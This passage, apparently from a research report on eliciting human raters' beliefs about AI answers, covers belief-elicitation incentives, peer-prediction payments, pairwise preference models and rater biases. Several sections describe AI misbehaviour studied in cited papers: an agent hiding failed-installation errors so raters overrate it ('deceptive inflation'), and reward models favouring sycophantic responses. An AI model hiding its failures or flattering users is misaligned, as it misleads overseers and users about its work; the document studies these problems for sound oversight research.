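In theory, the prize-chance method rewards honesty whatever a rater's attitude to risk. This is hard to test on real people because researchers don't know what credences an honest participant would report. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, solved this problem by telling participants the probability and then asking them to report it.

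### Reporting a known probability

Danz and colleagues recruited 299 undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the screen showed the chance that it had picked red, such as 8 in 10. Participants then stated the probability of red on a slider from 0 to 100, with an $8 prize at stake. To answer correctly, they only had to enter the chance shown on the screen.

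The experimenters told everyone that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of the prize. Groups differed in what else they learned about the payment. One group saw how its chance of winning with each colour of urn changed as the slider moved. The table counts any number other than the stated probability as a false report. The last column gives the share of all reports, where the stated probability was not 50%, that were either 50% or between 50% and the stated probability.

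| What participants learned about the payment | False reports, all rounds | When the probability was 0.5 | When it was 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.8 | Moved towards 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, with a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A description in words | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that accuracy is best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

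Showing people the exact incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports, and almost all of the increase came in rounds where the stated probability was not 0.5. False reports from the people shown the incentives missed the stated probability by an average of 17 points. Only 15% of this group reported the stated probability in every round, compared with 50% of those who knew only that accuracy was best. A fifth group started with no details but was shown, after each round, the chance of winning that its guesses had earned. Its false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

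The displayed chances make a report near 50 look attractive. Moving the slider from 80 to 70 lowers a participant's chance of winning the prize by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue. She has to weight these changes by the urns' probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, to see that the move lowers her overall chance by one point. When the calculator did this sum for participants, false reports were no more likely to move towards 50 than towards the nearer end of the scale. Some participants seem to have hedged on purpose. One explained that reporting 50 gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked. Risk aversion, measured in a separate task, did not predict who misreported.

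Danz and colleagues also asked 162 people to choose among the same pairs of chances without reporting a belief. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance. When the chance of red was 20%, half of them chose a pair that corresponded to a report closer to 50%.

Mistakes also cost participants little. With an $8 prize, reporting 70 instead of 80 cost 8 cents on average if that guess counted for payment. Participants made three guesses per round and the experimenters paid for one guess in each of two rounds, so any given guess had a 1 in 15 chance of counting, and the expected cost of the mistake was about half a cent.

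For an experimenter who wants to measure a shift in credence, the pull towards 50 matters more than the number of false reports. Danz and colleagues estimate that this pull moved reports 29% of the way to 50 when the probability was 0.2 or 0.8, and 15% of the way when it was 0.3 or 0.7. If raters judging the tax answer behaved the same way, they would still report 50 when their credence was 0.5, but would report 71 on average when it was 0.8. If the answer raised their credence from 0.5 to 0.8, their reports would therefore show an average rise of 0.21 instead of 0.30.

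The pull can also hide differences between groups. In another experiment, 142 students competed at adding numbers and then stated their chance of having come first in a group of four. Among those who saw no details of the incentives, men were 15 percentage points more confident than women with the same performance. Among those who saw the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. An experiment that compares two versions of a chatbot could miss a real difference in raters' credences for the same reason.

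Nobody has yet published a convincing independent repeat of the urn experiment. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, by Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, reanalyses the original data, which tests the calculations but not whether other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025) registered a replication in which participants predict outcomes of the UK National Lottery, whose odds are also known. He hoped to recruit 140 people at a conference, but in November 2025 the registry recorded a final sample of eight and listed no paper.

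### Paid against unpaid

All of these participants could win a prize, including those who knew least about how to win it. The experiment therefore shows that explaining the incentives can make reports worse, but it doesn't show that experimenters could do without incentives.

Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (*Experimental methods*, 2021) reviewed studies that compare paid reports with unpaid ones. They conclude that simply asking people what they believe seems to work about as well as the complex paid methods, and they suspect the complexity is why. They class scoring rules and the prize-chance method as "very complex", and lottery matching as somewhat less complex.

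Danz and colleagues read the evidence more favourably to payment, describing earlier studies as showing that paid methods work better than unpaid ones. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, cite some of the same research but write that, in the laboratory, reports under proper scoring rules predict people's own behaviour better than unpaid reports do and are no closer to the truth. If so, payment would be more useful to an experimenter who wants to know whether raters will follow a chatbot's advice than to one who wants accurate judgments of that advice.

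Burdea and Woon ran their own comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Its workers are more like the people who rate AI answers than undergraduates in a laboratory are. In December 2019, 470 Americans completed the study. Burdea and Woon paid 155 of them a flat 20 cents per report, 157 by lottery matching and 158 by the prize-chance method. People earned an average of 24 cents per report under lottery matching and 27 cents under the prize-chance method, so the groups differed more in what they were paid for than in how much they received.

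Participants first gave probabilities for events with known odds, such as the roll of a die. Average accuracy was the same under all three methods. The experimenters had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller one. Less educated participants were more accurate with either paid method than with the flat fee. Participants who were more attentive or better with numbers tended to give better reports under every method.

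Participants then stated how likely factual claims were to be true, such as that West Virginia belonged to the Confederacy, and how well others would do on the same claims. Here the payment method affected their reports. Reports of exactly 50 were most common with the flat fee, less common with lottery matching and least common with the prize-chance method. People who reported something other than 50 were also more likely to be on the correct side of it under the prize-chance method. Burdea and Woon suggest that the incentives made people think about the question long enough to form a belief.

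A later study by the same two researchers and a colleague is less favourable to payment. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, again compared the three methods on known probabilities. The prize-chance method produced systematically larger errors than unpaid reports, and lottery matching also reduced accuracy, though by less. People who were good at reasoning about probability made smaller errors with lottery matching, but not with the prize-chance method. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research centre that issued the paper, participants who found lottery matching difficult often tried harder and became more accurate, but those who struggled with the prize-chance method did not.

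### Effort, and whose credence it is

These results conflict less than they seem to. Payment can make a rater think harder, but it can also give her a reason to work out which report pays best, and she may get confused doing so. When the right probability is on the screen, thinking harder helps little, so confusion about the incentives can only make her report worse. When she has to recall some history or find an error in a chatbot's argument, the extra effort may improve her report more than the confusion harms it.

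This can explain why the prize-chance method drew reports towards 50 in one experiment and away from it in another. An unpaid worker in a hurry may leave the slider at 50 without thinking about the claim, while a student who has studied the table of chances may choose 50 as a hedge. But people still hedge when the questions are harder. In the urn experiment, participants later revised their probabilities after seeing balls drawn from the urn, which takes calculation. Where the correct answer was neither near the middle nor near the ends of the scale, 11.6% of those who saw the incentives reported exactly 50, compared with 2.9% of those who didn't.

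Unpaid raters can also have their own reasons to misreport. In *Belief elicitation under competing motivations*, Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue found that people who had not donated in an experiment tended to report that few others had, which made their own choice look normal. A simple payment did not reduce this bias. A rater who has already accepted a chatbot's answer might overstate her confidence in it for a similar reason.

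Effort may also change the credence itself, which is a harder problem. In a footnote, Charness and colleagues credit a reviewer with asking whether an experimenter wants the most accurate report of the truth or the person's "true" belief. Suppose an ordinary user skims the tax answer and ends with a credence of 0.8, while a rater with money at stake checks the date of the rule and ends with 0.2. Both report honestly. The second report is better evidence about whether the answer is correct, but it is a poor guide to how much the answer misleads the chatbot's users. Most of the studies above score a method by the accuracy of its reports, so a method that made casual readers more careful would score better even if the experimenter needed to study casual readers.

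Paying raters for accuracy can tempt them to look answers up, as participants did in the early version of Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting study. Crowdworkers can now also ask another chatbot. This can make an answer seem less persuasive than it is. A wrong answer about a tax rule might raise the average credence from 50 to 80 among raters who rely on it. If a fifth of raters looked up the rule and reported 0 instead, the overall average would be 64, and the measured rise would be 14 points instead of 30. Asking about invented facts removes the temptation, but it can't test raters who use their own knowledge. A time limit helps, but it also prevents legitimate checking.

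For crowdworkers who judge AI answers, the evidence favours keeping the payment simple. One option is to tell raters truthfully that accurate reports give them the best chance of a bonus, and to offer the formula to anyone who asks. In the urn experiment, only one of the 60 people who were told this asked for the formula. Danz and colleagues are still uneasy about this option, since they think incentives should work because people understand them.

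Charness and colleagues prefer paid methods that people can follow, but acknowledge that few studies have tested whether such methods beat unpaid reports. For example, an experimenter could show a rater ten similar answers, ask how many are correct, and pay her a prize if her number is exactly right. If she gives each answer the same credence and treats them as independent, her best guess is 8 whenever that credence is between 0.73 and 0.82. However, the guess gives no information about any particular answer, and it is misleading if the answers are either all right or all wrong. A rater who thinks there is an 80% chance that all ten are right and a 20% chance that none are should guess 10, even though her credence in each answer is 80%.

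### Paying without an answer key

All the payment methods described so far require experimenters to know which answers are correct. They often don't know this for difficult AI outputs, such as a long proof or a legal analysis that specialists dispute. They can still base payments on how raters' reports compare with each other. But paying only for agreement would encourage a rater who found a mistake to hide it if she expected the others to miss it.

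In 2004, the economist Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, in which each rater gives her own verdict and predicts how many others will give each verdict. She earns more if her verdict is more common than raters predicted.

Suppose half of a chatbot's tax answers are convincing and look right to 80% of raters, while the other half are unconvincing and look right to only 40%. Raters know these percentages but not which kind of answer they are reading. If an answer looks right to a rater, there is a 2/3 chance that it is a convincing one, so she expects 67% of raters to call it correct. If it looks wrong to her, she expects 50% to call it correct. Raters who have a given impression of an answer therefore expect that impression to be more common than other raters do.

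The serum pays a rater ln(actual share / predicted share) for her verdict, where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If the answer is convincing and everyone is honest, 80% of raters say "correct" against a predicted 63%, so each of them earns ln(0.80/0.63), or 0.24. The other 20% say "incorrect" against a predicted 36%, and each loses 0.59. (The predicted shares need not sum to 100%, because they are geometric means.) The table gives the pay for both kinds of answer, and what a rater can expect given her own impression.

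| Verdict | Pay, convincing answer | Pay, unconvincing answer | Expected pay if it looks right to her | Expected pay if it looks wrong to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | +0.24 | −0.34 | +0.05 | −0.19 |
| "Incorrect" | −0.59 | +0.34 | −0.28 | +0.11 |

In both cases, the rater does best by saying what she thinks. A separate payment, set by the logarithmic rule, rewards accurate predictions. In practice, an experimenter would add a constant so that nobody owed money.

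The Bayesian truth serum needs many raters and is hard to explain. It also assumes that raters maximise expected pay and share the same starting beliefs, so that they differ only in their impressions. *Simple bets to elicit private signals* (Baillon and Xu, 2021) replaces the serum's two questions with one bet. The rater wins a prize if she correctly predicts whether the answer she read will get a higher or lower approval rate than another answer picked at random from the same collection.

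With the numbers above, if an answer looks right to a rater, she has a 1/3 chance of winning by betting on "higher" and a 1/6 chance by betting on "lower". If it looks wrong to her, the chances are 1/8 and 3/8. In the remaining cases there is a tie, and neither bet wins. Again she does best to follow her impression, and because the prize is fixed, risk aversion makes no difference. Raters may start with different beliefs, but each must have the same expectations of every answer in the collection before reading it, so an experimenter should not mix easy arithmetic questions with hard legal ones.

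The approval rate can be the share of other raters who bet on "higher". A rater then does best by betting honestly if everyone else does, but Baillon and Xu do not rule out other stable outcomes. For example, if everyone reversed their bets, choosing "lower" for answers they believed, no single rater would gain by switching back.

Both methods reveal a rater's impression, such as "looks right", rather than a numerical credence, and raters may differ in how confident they must be before they describe an answer that way. With the serum, raters can choose among several levels of confidence instead of two verdicts, but they then have to predict how many people will choose each level.

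### When everyone believes the same wrong answer

The two kinds of tax answer in the example differ in how many people they convince, not necessarily in whether they are correct. Suppose the answer that cites the lapsed rule is one of the convincing ones. Under the serum, the 80% of raters who call it correct each earn 0.24, even though they are wrong, because their belief is more common than people predicted. Anyone who calls it incorrect loses 0.59.

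Now suppose one rater knows that the rule has lapsed and that most people will miss this. She can expect to earn 0.24 by calling the answer correct and to lose 0.59 by calling it incorrect, so she does better under the serum by lying. Under Baillon and Xu's method, she should bet that the wrong answer will get the higher approval rate. Both methods assume that a rater's own impression is a guide to other people's, which isn't true in her case.

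Bayesian truth serum can pay more for a minority verdict than for the majority one. Suppose 30% of raters spot the lapsed rule and predict that 70% of people will miss it, while those who miss it predict that 95% of people will call the answer correct. "Incorrect" then gets 30% of verdicts against a predicted share of about 9%, so it earns more than "correct". But this works only if some raters see the error and the others don't expect them to. If every rater misses the error, no payment based on their reports alone can penalise the mistake, because the reports contain no evidence of it.

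That is a serious defect for a developer who wants to use raters' verdicts as a record of which answers are correct, but it matters much less to an experimenter who wants to know what raters believe. If an answer has persuaded the raters, "correct" is their honest report, and the serum should reward it. The experimenter still needs an answer key to show that their credences moved away from the truth, but specialists can supply one later for a sample of the answers. The lone expert remains a problem for both the developer and the experimenter, because the payment gives her a reason to conceal her doubt. An experimenter can reduce this problem by recruiting raters with similar knowledge, so that few of them can foresee what will fool the rest.

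## Pairwise preferences

Developers often show a rater two answers to the same question and ask which she prefers, rather than asking whether each is correct. She can choose quickly and doesn't have to express anything as a number. But an experimenter needs several assumptions to infer her credence in either answer from her preference.

### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score and assumes that

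P(rater prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. An experimenter can also work backwards, because d equals the log-odds of the preference. In RLHF, the reward model typically learns its scores from human choices in this way.

A score has no specified meaning in the model. We generously assume that it is the log-odds of the rater's credence that the answer is correct. The table shows two raters who judge different pairs of answers.

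| Credence in A | Credence in B | Log-odds of A | Log-odds of B | Difference | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.81 | 69% |
| 0.36 | 0.20 | −0.58 | −1.39 | 0.81 | 69% |

Pairwise choices determine the difference between two answers' scores but not the scores' overall level. The Bradley-Terry model can therefore predict the same choices for a rater who thinks both answers are probably right and a rater who thinks both are probably wrong. Its scores are identifiable only up to an additive constant, as *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, and only if enough comparisons link the answers. Raters seldom compare answers to different questions, such as one about tax and one about chemistry, so each question may have its own unknown constant.

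This is a serious limitation for measuring how much answers mislead people. If both answers in every pair have the persuasive style from the earlier examples, each gains 1.39 in log-odds, so the difference between them stays the same, and so do the rater's choices. An experimenter who instead pairs a plain answer with a persuasive version of the same answer might expect raters to choose the persuasive one 80% of the time, but a rater who sees the two side by side will notice that they make the same claim. Her credence in both should then be equal, and her choice would show only which style she likes.

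### Two answers, one of them right

Pairwise choices can determine the level of a rater's credences if a question has two possible answers and exactly one of them must be right, as in the debates about science-fiction stories. The two credences then sum to 1, so their log-odds are equal and opposite. A log-odds difference of 0.81 means log-odds of about +0.41 and −0.41, or credences of about 0.60 and 0.40.

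However, this calculation assumes that we know how noisy the rater's choices are. A more general version of the model replaces d with βd, where β measures how closely her choices follow the scores. If β is close to zero, she chooses almost at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the answer with the higher score. We can estimate only the product βd from her choices. If she prefers A 69% of the time, her credence in A is 0.60 if β is 1, but 0.69 if β is 0.5 and 0.55 if β is 2.

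A change in noise can therefore look like a change in credence. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in score, so a simulated rater who chose correctly 90% of the time would do so 75% of the time. If a long, misleading argument produced this drop among human raters, a model with β fixed at 1 would estimate that their credence in the right answer fell from 0.75 to 0.63. But the raters may have been tired by the end of the argument and chosen more carelessly, with no change in credence.

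Raters also differ from each other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each rater her own β, but notes that a single number can't capture how a rater's consistency varies between contexts. If each rater picks the answer she thinks is more likely to be correct, her choice is the same as a verdict with an acceptance threshold of 0.5. The share who prefer A then leaves the group's average credence as uncertain as an acceptance rate does.

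Comparing more pairs doesn't necessarily reveal how raters differ. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. If each rater judges one pair, every pair will split evenly, as if nobody had a preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify such a mixture of raters and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. In this example, full rankings would show that nobody puts B first.

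### What else raters reward

So far we have assumed that raters choose only by correctness. In practice, they also respond to an answer's tone, its length and whether it agrees with the user.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the effect of tone. The researchers had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, either with hidden instructions to sound cautious, assertive, simple or complex, or with no instruction about tone. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each response from 1 to 5. Another group checked the responses for specific errors and was told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of responses marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

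| Style | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 12 errors in 59 responses, 6 in 48 and 14 in 57. If the counts are that small, the true error rates may not differ much between styles. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between crowdworkers and researchers, which is large for the assertive responses and for those with no instruction.

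Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). Assertive responses may have scored well because raters believed them, because raters liked the tone, or because better responses also sounded more assertive. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors noticed by one group of crowdworkers affected another group's quality scores much less than refusals did. The raters scored responses individually, but raters who choose between two responses may well weigh facts and tone in a similar way.

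Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied people's actual choices between responses. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two responses to a user who stated one of these misconceptions. One response explained why the user was wrong, and the other argued persuasively that the user was right. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

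The paper's more striking figures come from a reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2, not from the crowdworkers. The reward model scored the sycophantic response higher than a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95% of misconceptions. When the truthful response included an explanation, the model still scored the sycophantic one higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

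The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the sycophantic response didn't flatter them. Those who preferred it may have believed it, or they may have thought it better written. The answer key is also least reliable for the hardest group of misconceptions, where the effect was largest. That group includes the claims that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that processed food has made human diets worse, which a well-informed person might defend. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true.

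An analysis of 15,000 existing choices between AI responses found that, other things being equal, responses that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be chosen, but so were truthful ones. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred responses in three sets of preference data validated the user slightly more on average, but often did so most strongly where agreement was appropriate. Raters who prefer a response that agrees with the user are therefore not always choosing an incorrect one.

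Later studies help separate preference from correctness. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) kept style nearly constant by having one model write two similar responses and then adding factual errors to one. Human raters called 18% of pairs a tie and preferred the more accurate response in 77% of the rest. They therefore picked the right response in about 63% of all pairs and the wrong one in 19%. Style can explain few of these mistakes, so the raters probably missed the factual errors, many of which were not obvious.

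Other studies found that raters respond to signs of reliability. In *Search Arena* (2025), people compared AI systems that search the web. Citations that supported a response's claims made it more likely to win (regression coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claims had no significant effect. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), raters judging answers to research questions were more discerning. They preferred fewer citations from a wider range of sources, and penalised responses whose citations didn't match the reference list. But they favoured longer responses. Length changed the estimated win rate by 21.4%, while the paper's measure of differences in content had no significant effect.

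In conversations about personal matters and opinions, people can prefer a system without thinking its advice is better. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen system understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

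However, liking and trust sometimes rise or fall together. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality and had more confidence in the system's capability and reliability. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a deliberately objective system scored lower than an ordinary one on both satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26), but the study's two sycophantic versions did not score higher than the ordinary one on either measure.

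### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater may also prefer the worse of two outcomes because she is mistaken about what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such choices mathematically. In one of its examples, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. If an installation fails, the agent can hide the error message. When the log shows no message, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation.

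In their model, the rater assigns a probability to everything that could have happened, given what she saw. She then compares the two logs by their expected value under those probabilities. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, except that d is now the difference in expected value. The rater's probabilities don't have to be reasonable, as long as they sum to 1.

Suppose a rater values no attempt at 0, a failure with a visible error at −5 and a hidden failure at −6. If she thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure and otherwise means no attempt, its expected value is −0.6. With β = 1, she will prefer it to a log with a visible error 99% of the time. If she thinks the chance is 90%, its expected value is −5.4, and she will prefer it only 40% of the time. Training on the choices she makes when she thinks the chance is 10% would teach the agent to hide its failures.

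Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent makes the rater overestimate its results more than the best possible agent would, and looks better to her as a result. They contrast it with *overjustification*, in which the agent does worse work to prevent the rater from underestimating it, for example by filling the log with unwanted details. They prove that if raters' choices favour behaviour that isn't truly the best over behaviour that is, the favoured behaviour has at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

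The model also shows why choices alone can't reveal what a rater believes. Her expected value of −0.6 for the silent log could come from a 10% chance of something she values at −6, a 20% chance of something she values at −3 or a 60% chance of something she values at −1. We can work out either the probability or the value if we know the other, but if we know neither, we learn only their product. Lang and colleagues cite a result by Mindermann and Armstrong that, without further assumptions, an observer can't learn both a person's values and how she makes choices.

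Lang and colleagues mainly study the case in which an analyst knows the rater's beliefs and wants to learn her values. Even unlimited comparisons may not fully determine those values. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The rater's choices depend only on the average of her values for these two outcomes, weighted by her beliefs. If one value were higher and the other correspondingly lower, she would make the same choices. Lang and colleagues call what remains unknown the *ambiguity*. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the analyst's account of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

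They tested the idea on four small problems with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF never produced the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs did so in three of the four. They attribute one of these successes to luck, since the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain.

An experimenter who studies credences has the opposite problem, because inferring a rater's beliefs requires knowing the rater's values. Suppose a rater values a correct answer at 1 and a wrong one at 0 and cares about nothing else. Her expected value for an answer is then her credence that it is correct. Her choices depend on the difference between two credences rather than the difference between their log-odds, so she chooses between answers at 0.90 and 0.80 just as she does between answers at 0.20 and 0.10. Her choices therefore don't reveal how high either credence is. If there are more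 than two possible outcomes, knowing her values also isn't enough to infer her probabilities, since many sets of probabilities give the same expected value.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a rater's beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a proof is correct or a robot has grasped a ball, because in practice nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer. In their model, a rater believes each feature is present to some degree, and her feedback is the sum of these degrees, each multiplied by how much she likes the feature. In an early RLHF experiment that they discuss, a simulated robot hand moved in front of a ball, and some raters approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. An analyst who knew about this mistake could treat their approval as evidence that they valued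 grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

This works without ambiguity only if the rater's beliefs vary enough between observations. Suppose she cares about correctness and clear writing, and believes that every clearly written answer is correct and every unclear one is wrong. The analyst can infer from her feedback how much she values the two features together, but not how much she values each. To separate them, the analyst would need answers that the rater believes are clear but wrong, or correct but unclear. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when no such ambiguity remains.

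They also consider a broader model that *covers* the true one, since an analyst won't know exactly which features a rater has in mind. A covering model can represent every combination of values and feedback compatible with the true model. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, if the rater's features are a linear function of these representations. The proposal is theoretical, and they don't test it on people. It is meant to infer what raters value, so it would not necessarily reveal what raters believe.

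### Repairs

Asking raters how strongly they prefer one answer can get more information from each choice. A single judgment of "much better" or "slightly better" gives some indication of how far apart the rater's credences in the two answers are. It doesn't show how high those credences are, since a rater might say "slightly better" both for credences of 0.90 and 0.80 and for credences of 0.36 and 0.20. The labels may also mix correctness with other qualities. In the instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), "much better" applies when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, but also when they differ greatly in readability and formatting.

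Weak preferences can also be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models.

Another fix is to let raters say that both answers are wrong. If a rater counts an answer as wrong when her credence in it is below 0.5, she would respond differently to the two rows of the first table. She would choose A when her credences in A and B are 0.90 and 0.80, but "both wrong" when they are 0.36 and 0.20. The experimenter should still ask which answer is more likely to be right, because "both wrong" doesn't show which one the rater favors.

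Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad", but an answer can be bad without being wrong. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that human judges' standards have risen. If so, a growing number of "both are bad" votes needn't mean that credences have fallen. Ties are ambiguous too. According to *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), they make up 30 to 40% of the votes in three datasets of such votes and are especially common for very easy questions and for highly objective ones. A tie may therefore mean that both answers are clearly right, which a separate "both correct" option would show.

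*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) told raters to put correctness first and to consider style only when the answers were otherwise equal. Its fourth option, "both bad / cannot judge", groups raters who think both answers are probably wrong with raters who have no idea, an ambiguity much like that of a 50 on a confidence scale. The raters also saw a reference answer, so their choices can't show whether a response would mislead someone without one.

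The most direct fix is to ask raters separately how likely each answer is to be correct. These absolute questions can supply both the level and the scale that pairwise preferences lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that two such questions with different cut-offs are enough if scores follow a bell curve. Suppose 84% of judgments put an answer's chance of being correct above 50%, and half put it above 80%. In log-odds, the cut-offs are 0 and 1.39, so the bell curve has a mean of 1.39 and a standard deviation of about 1.39. Raters could also choose between a bet on the answer and a lottery with known odds, which would provide a fixed point of comparison.

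*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) argues for combining comparisons with separate ratings. Raters who compared the aesthetic quality of images or other works agreed more closely on the ranking than raters who scored them one at a time. Scorers differed widely in how they used the scale, and the share of scores that were the highest or lowest possible ranged from 10% to 81% between scorers. Comparisons can therefore help rank answers, while separate ratings show whether raters think any of them are good.

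However, the two questions can influence each other. Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality scores were more closely related to errors when the same people had just checked for those errors. They also showed crowdworkers some responses written for a different request, and the crowdworkers marked these as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. A low opinion of a response can apparently affect judgments of its correctness. Using different raters for the two questions prevents one answer from influencing the other, but a rater's general impression of a response can still affect their judgment of its correctness.

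Even a well-worded correctness question can give a misleading result if raters see two answers at once. Suppose a rater would give each of two answers to a tax question a credence of 0.8 if she read it alone, and treats their correctness as independent. If she then sees them together and notices that they contradict each other, she can rule out both being right. Her credence in each falls to about 0.44, with a chance of about 0.11 that both are wrong. Most chatbot users see only one answer. To measure how much that answer misleads them, an experimenter should show it alone and ask for a credence before showing any alternative.

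## Choosing the baseline for a probability shift

If a rater reads an answer and reports a credence of 0.8, the experimenter needs a baseline to subtract from it to measure a shift. In the opening example, the baseline was the rater's credence, just before reading, that the chatbot's answer would be correct. But until she sees the answer, "the answer is correct" doesn't refer to any particular claim about tax law, so her credence can only express how much she trusts the chatbot on questions of this kind. Once she sees the answer, the same words refer to a specific claim, and she may already have a view on it.

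### Three baselines

One solution is to list the candidate answers and ask the rater for her credence in each before she sees any of the AI's output. The shift in her credence in the AI's answer then measures the combined effect of the answer and the argument for it.

To measure an argument's effect, an experimenter can show the rater the answer alone, take a rating, then show the argument and take a second rating. The first rating already reflects the rater's trust in the chatbot, so the shift between the two ratings measures what the argument added.

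The experimenter can also assign raters at random to read different texts and compare the groups' average credences in the same claim. If the comparison group reads only the answer, the difference is the effect of the argument shown to the other group. If it reads a plainer version of the same argument, the difference is the effect of style. If it reads an argument for a rival answer, the difference combines the effects of both texts.

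Suppose a tax question has two candidate answers, A and B, and B is right. (The numbers here are invented.) A rater gives A a credence of 0.3. She believes the chatbot gets 80% of such questions right, whichever answer is correct. The chatbot says A. By Bayes' rule, her odds on A rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a credence of 0.63. She then reads the argument for A, finds it thin and lowers her credence to 0.5. A second group of raters with the same initial views reads an argument for B and ends with a credence of 0.1 in A.

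| Baseline | Credence at baseline | Shift to 0.5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot before it answers | 0.80 | −0.30 | −1.39 |
| Credence in A before the chatbot answers | 0.30 | +0.20 | +0.85 |
| Credence in A after the bare answer | 0.63 | −0.13 | −0.54 |
| Second group, after an argument for B | 0.10 | +0.40 | +2.20 |

Since A is wrong, a positive shift is a move away from the truth. The chatbot's output as a whole misled the rater, although its argument moved her back towards the truth. The first row obscures this. More than half of the fall from 0.80 happened when she learned that the answer was A, which she had thought unlikely. If the chatbot had said B, her credence that it was right would have risen to 0.90 before she read any argument. The largest shift, in the last row, is the difference between two groups' credences after they read the two texts, not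 a rise in anyone's credence from 0.1 to 0.5.

Raters' credence in the candidate answers is usually the best baseline for measuring how much a chatbot misleads its users. But it doesn't suit open-ended questions, because nobody can list the candidates in advance, and a list might suggest an answer the rater would never have considered. For these questions, the experimenter can instead show the claim on its own, without saying that an AI made it, and ask how likely it is to be true.

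*Steering clear of experimental economics hazards*, a blog post on experimental design, warns that if the comparison group reads nothing, the effect depends on beliefs the experimenter doesn't control. Suppose a hedged answer leads everyone who reads it to a credence of 0.7. A rater who started at 0.3 goes up by 0.4 and one who started at 0.9 goes down by 0.2, so the average rise of 0.1 describes neither of them. Researchers also use such experiments to estimate how beliefs affect actions. Vilfort and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, found that with an uninformed comparison group, some common methods for doing this can give some people's effects a negative weight.

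### Asking the same person twice

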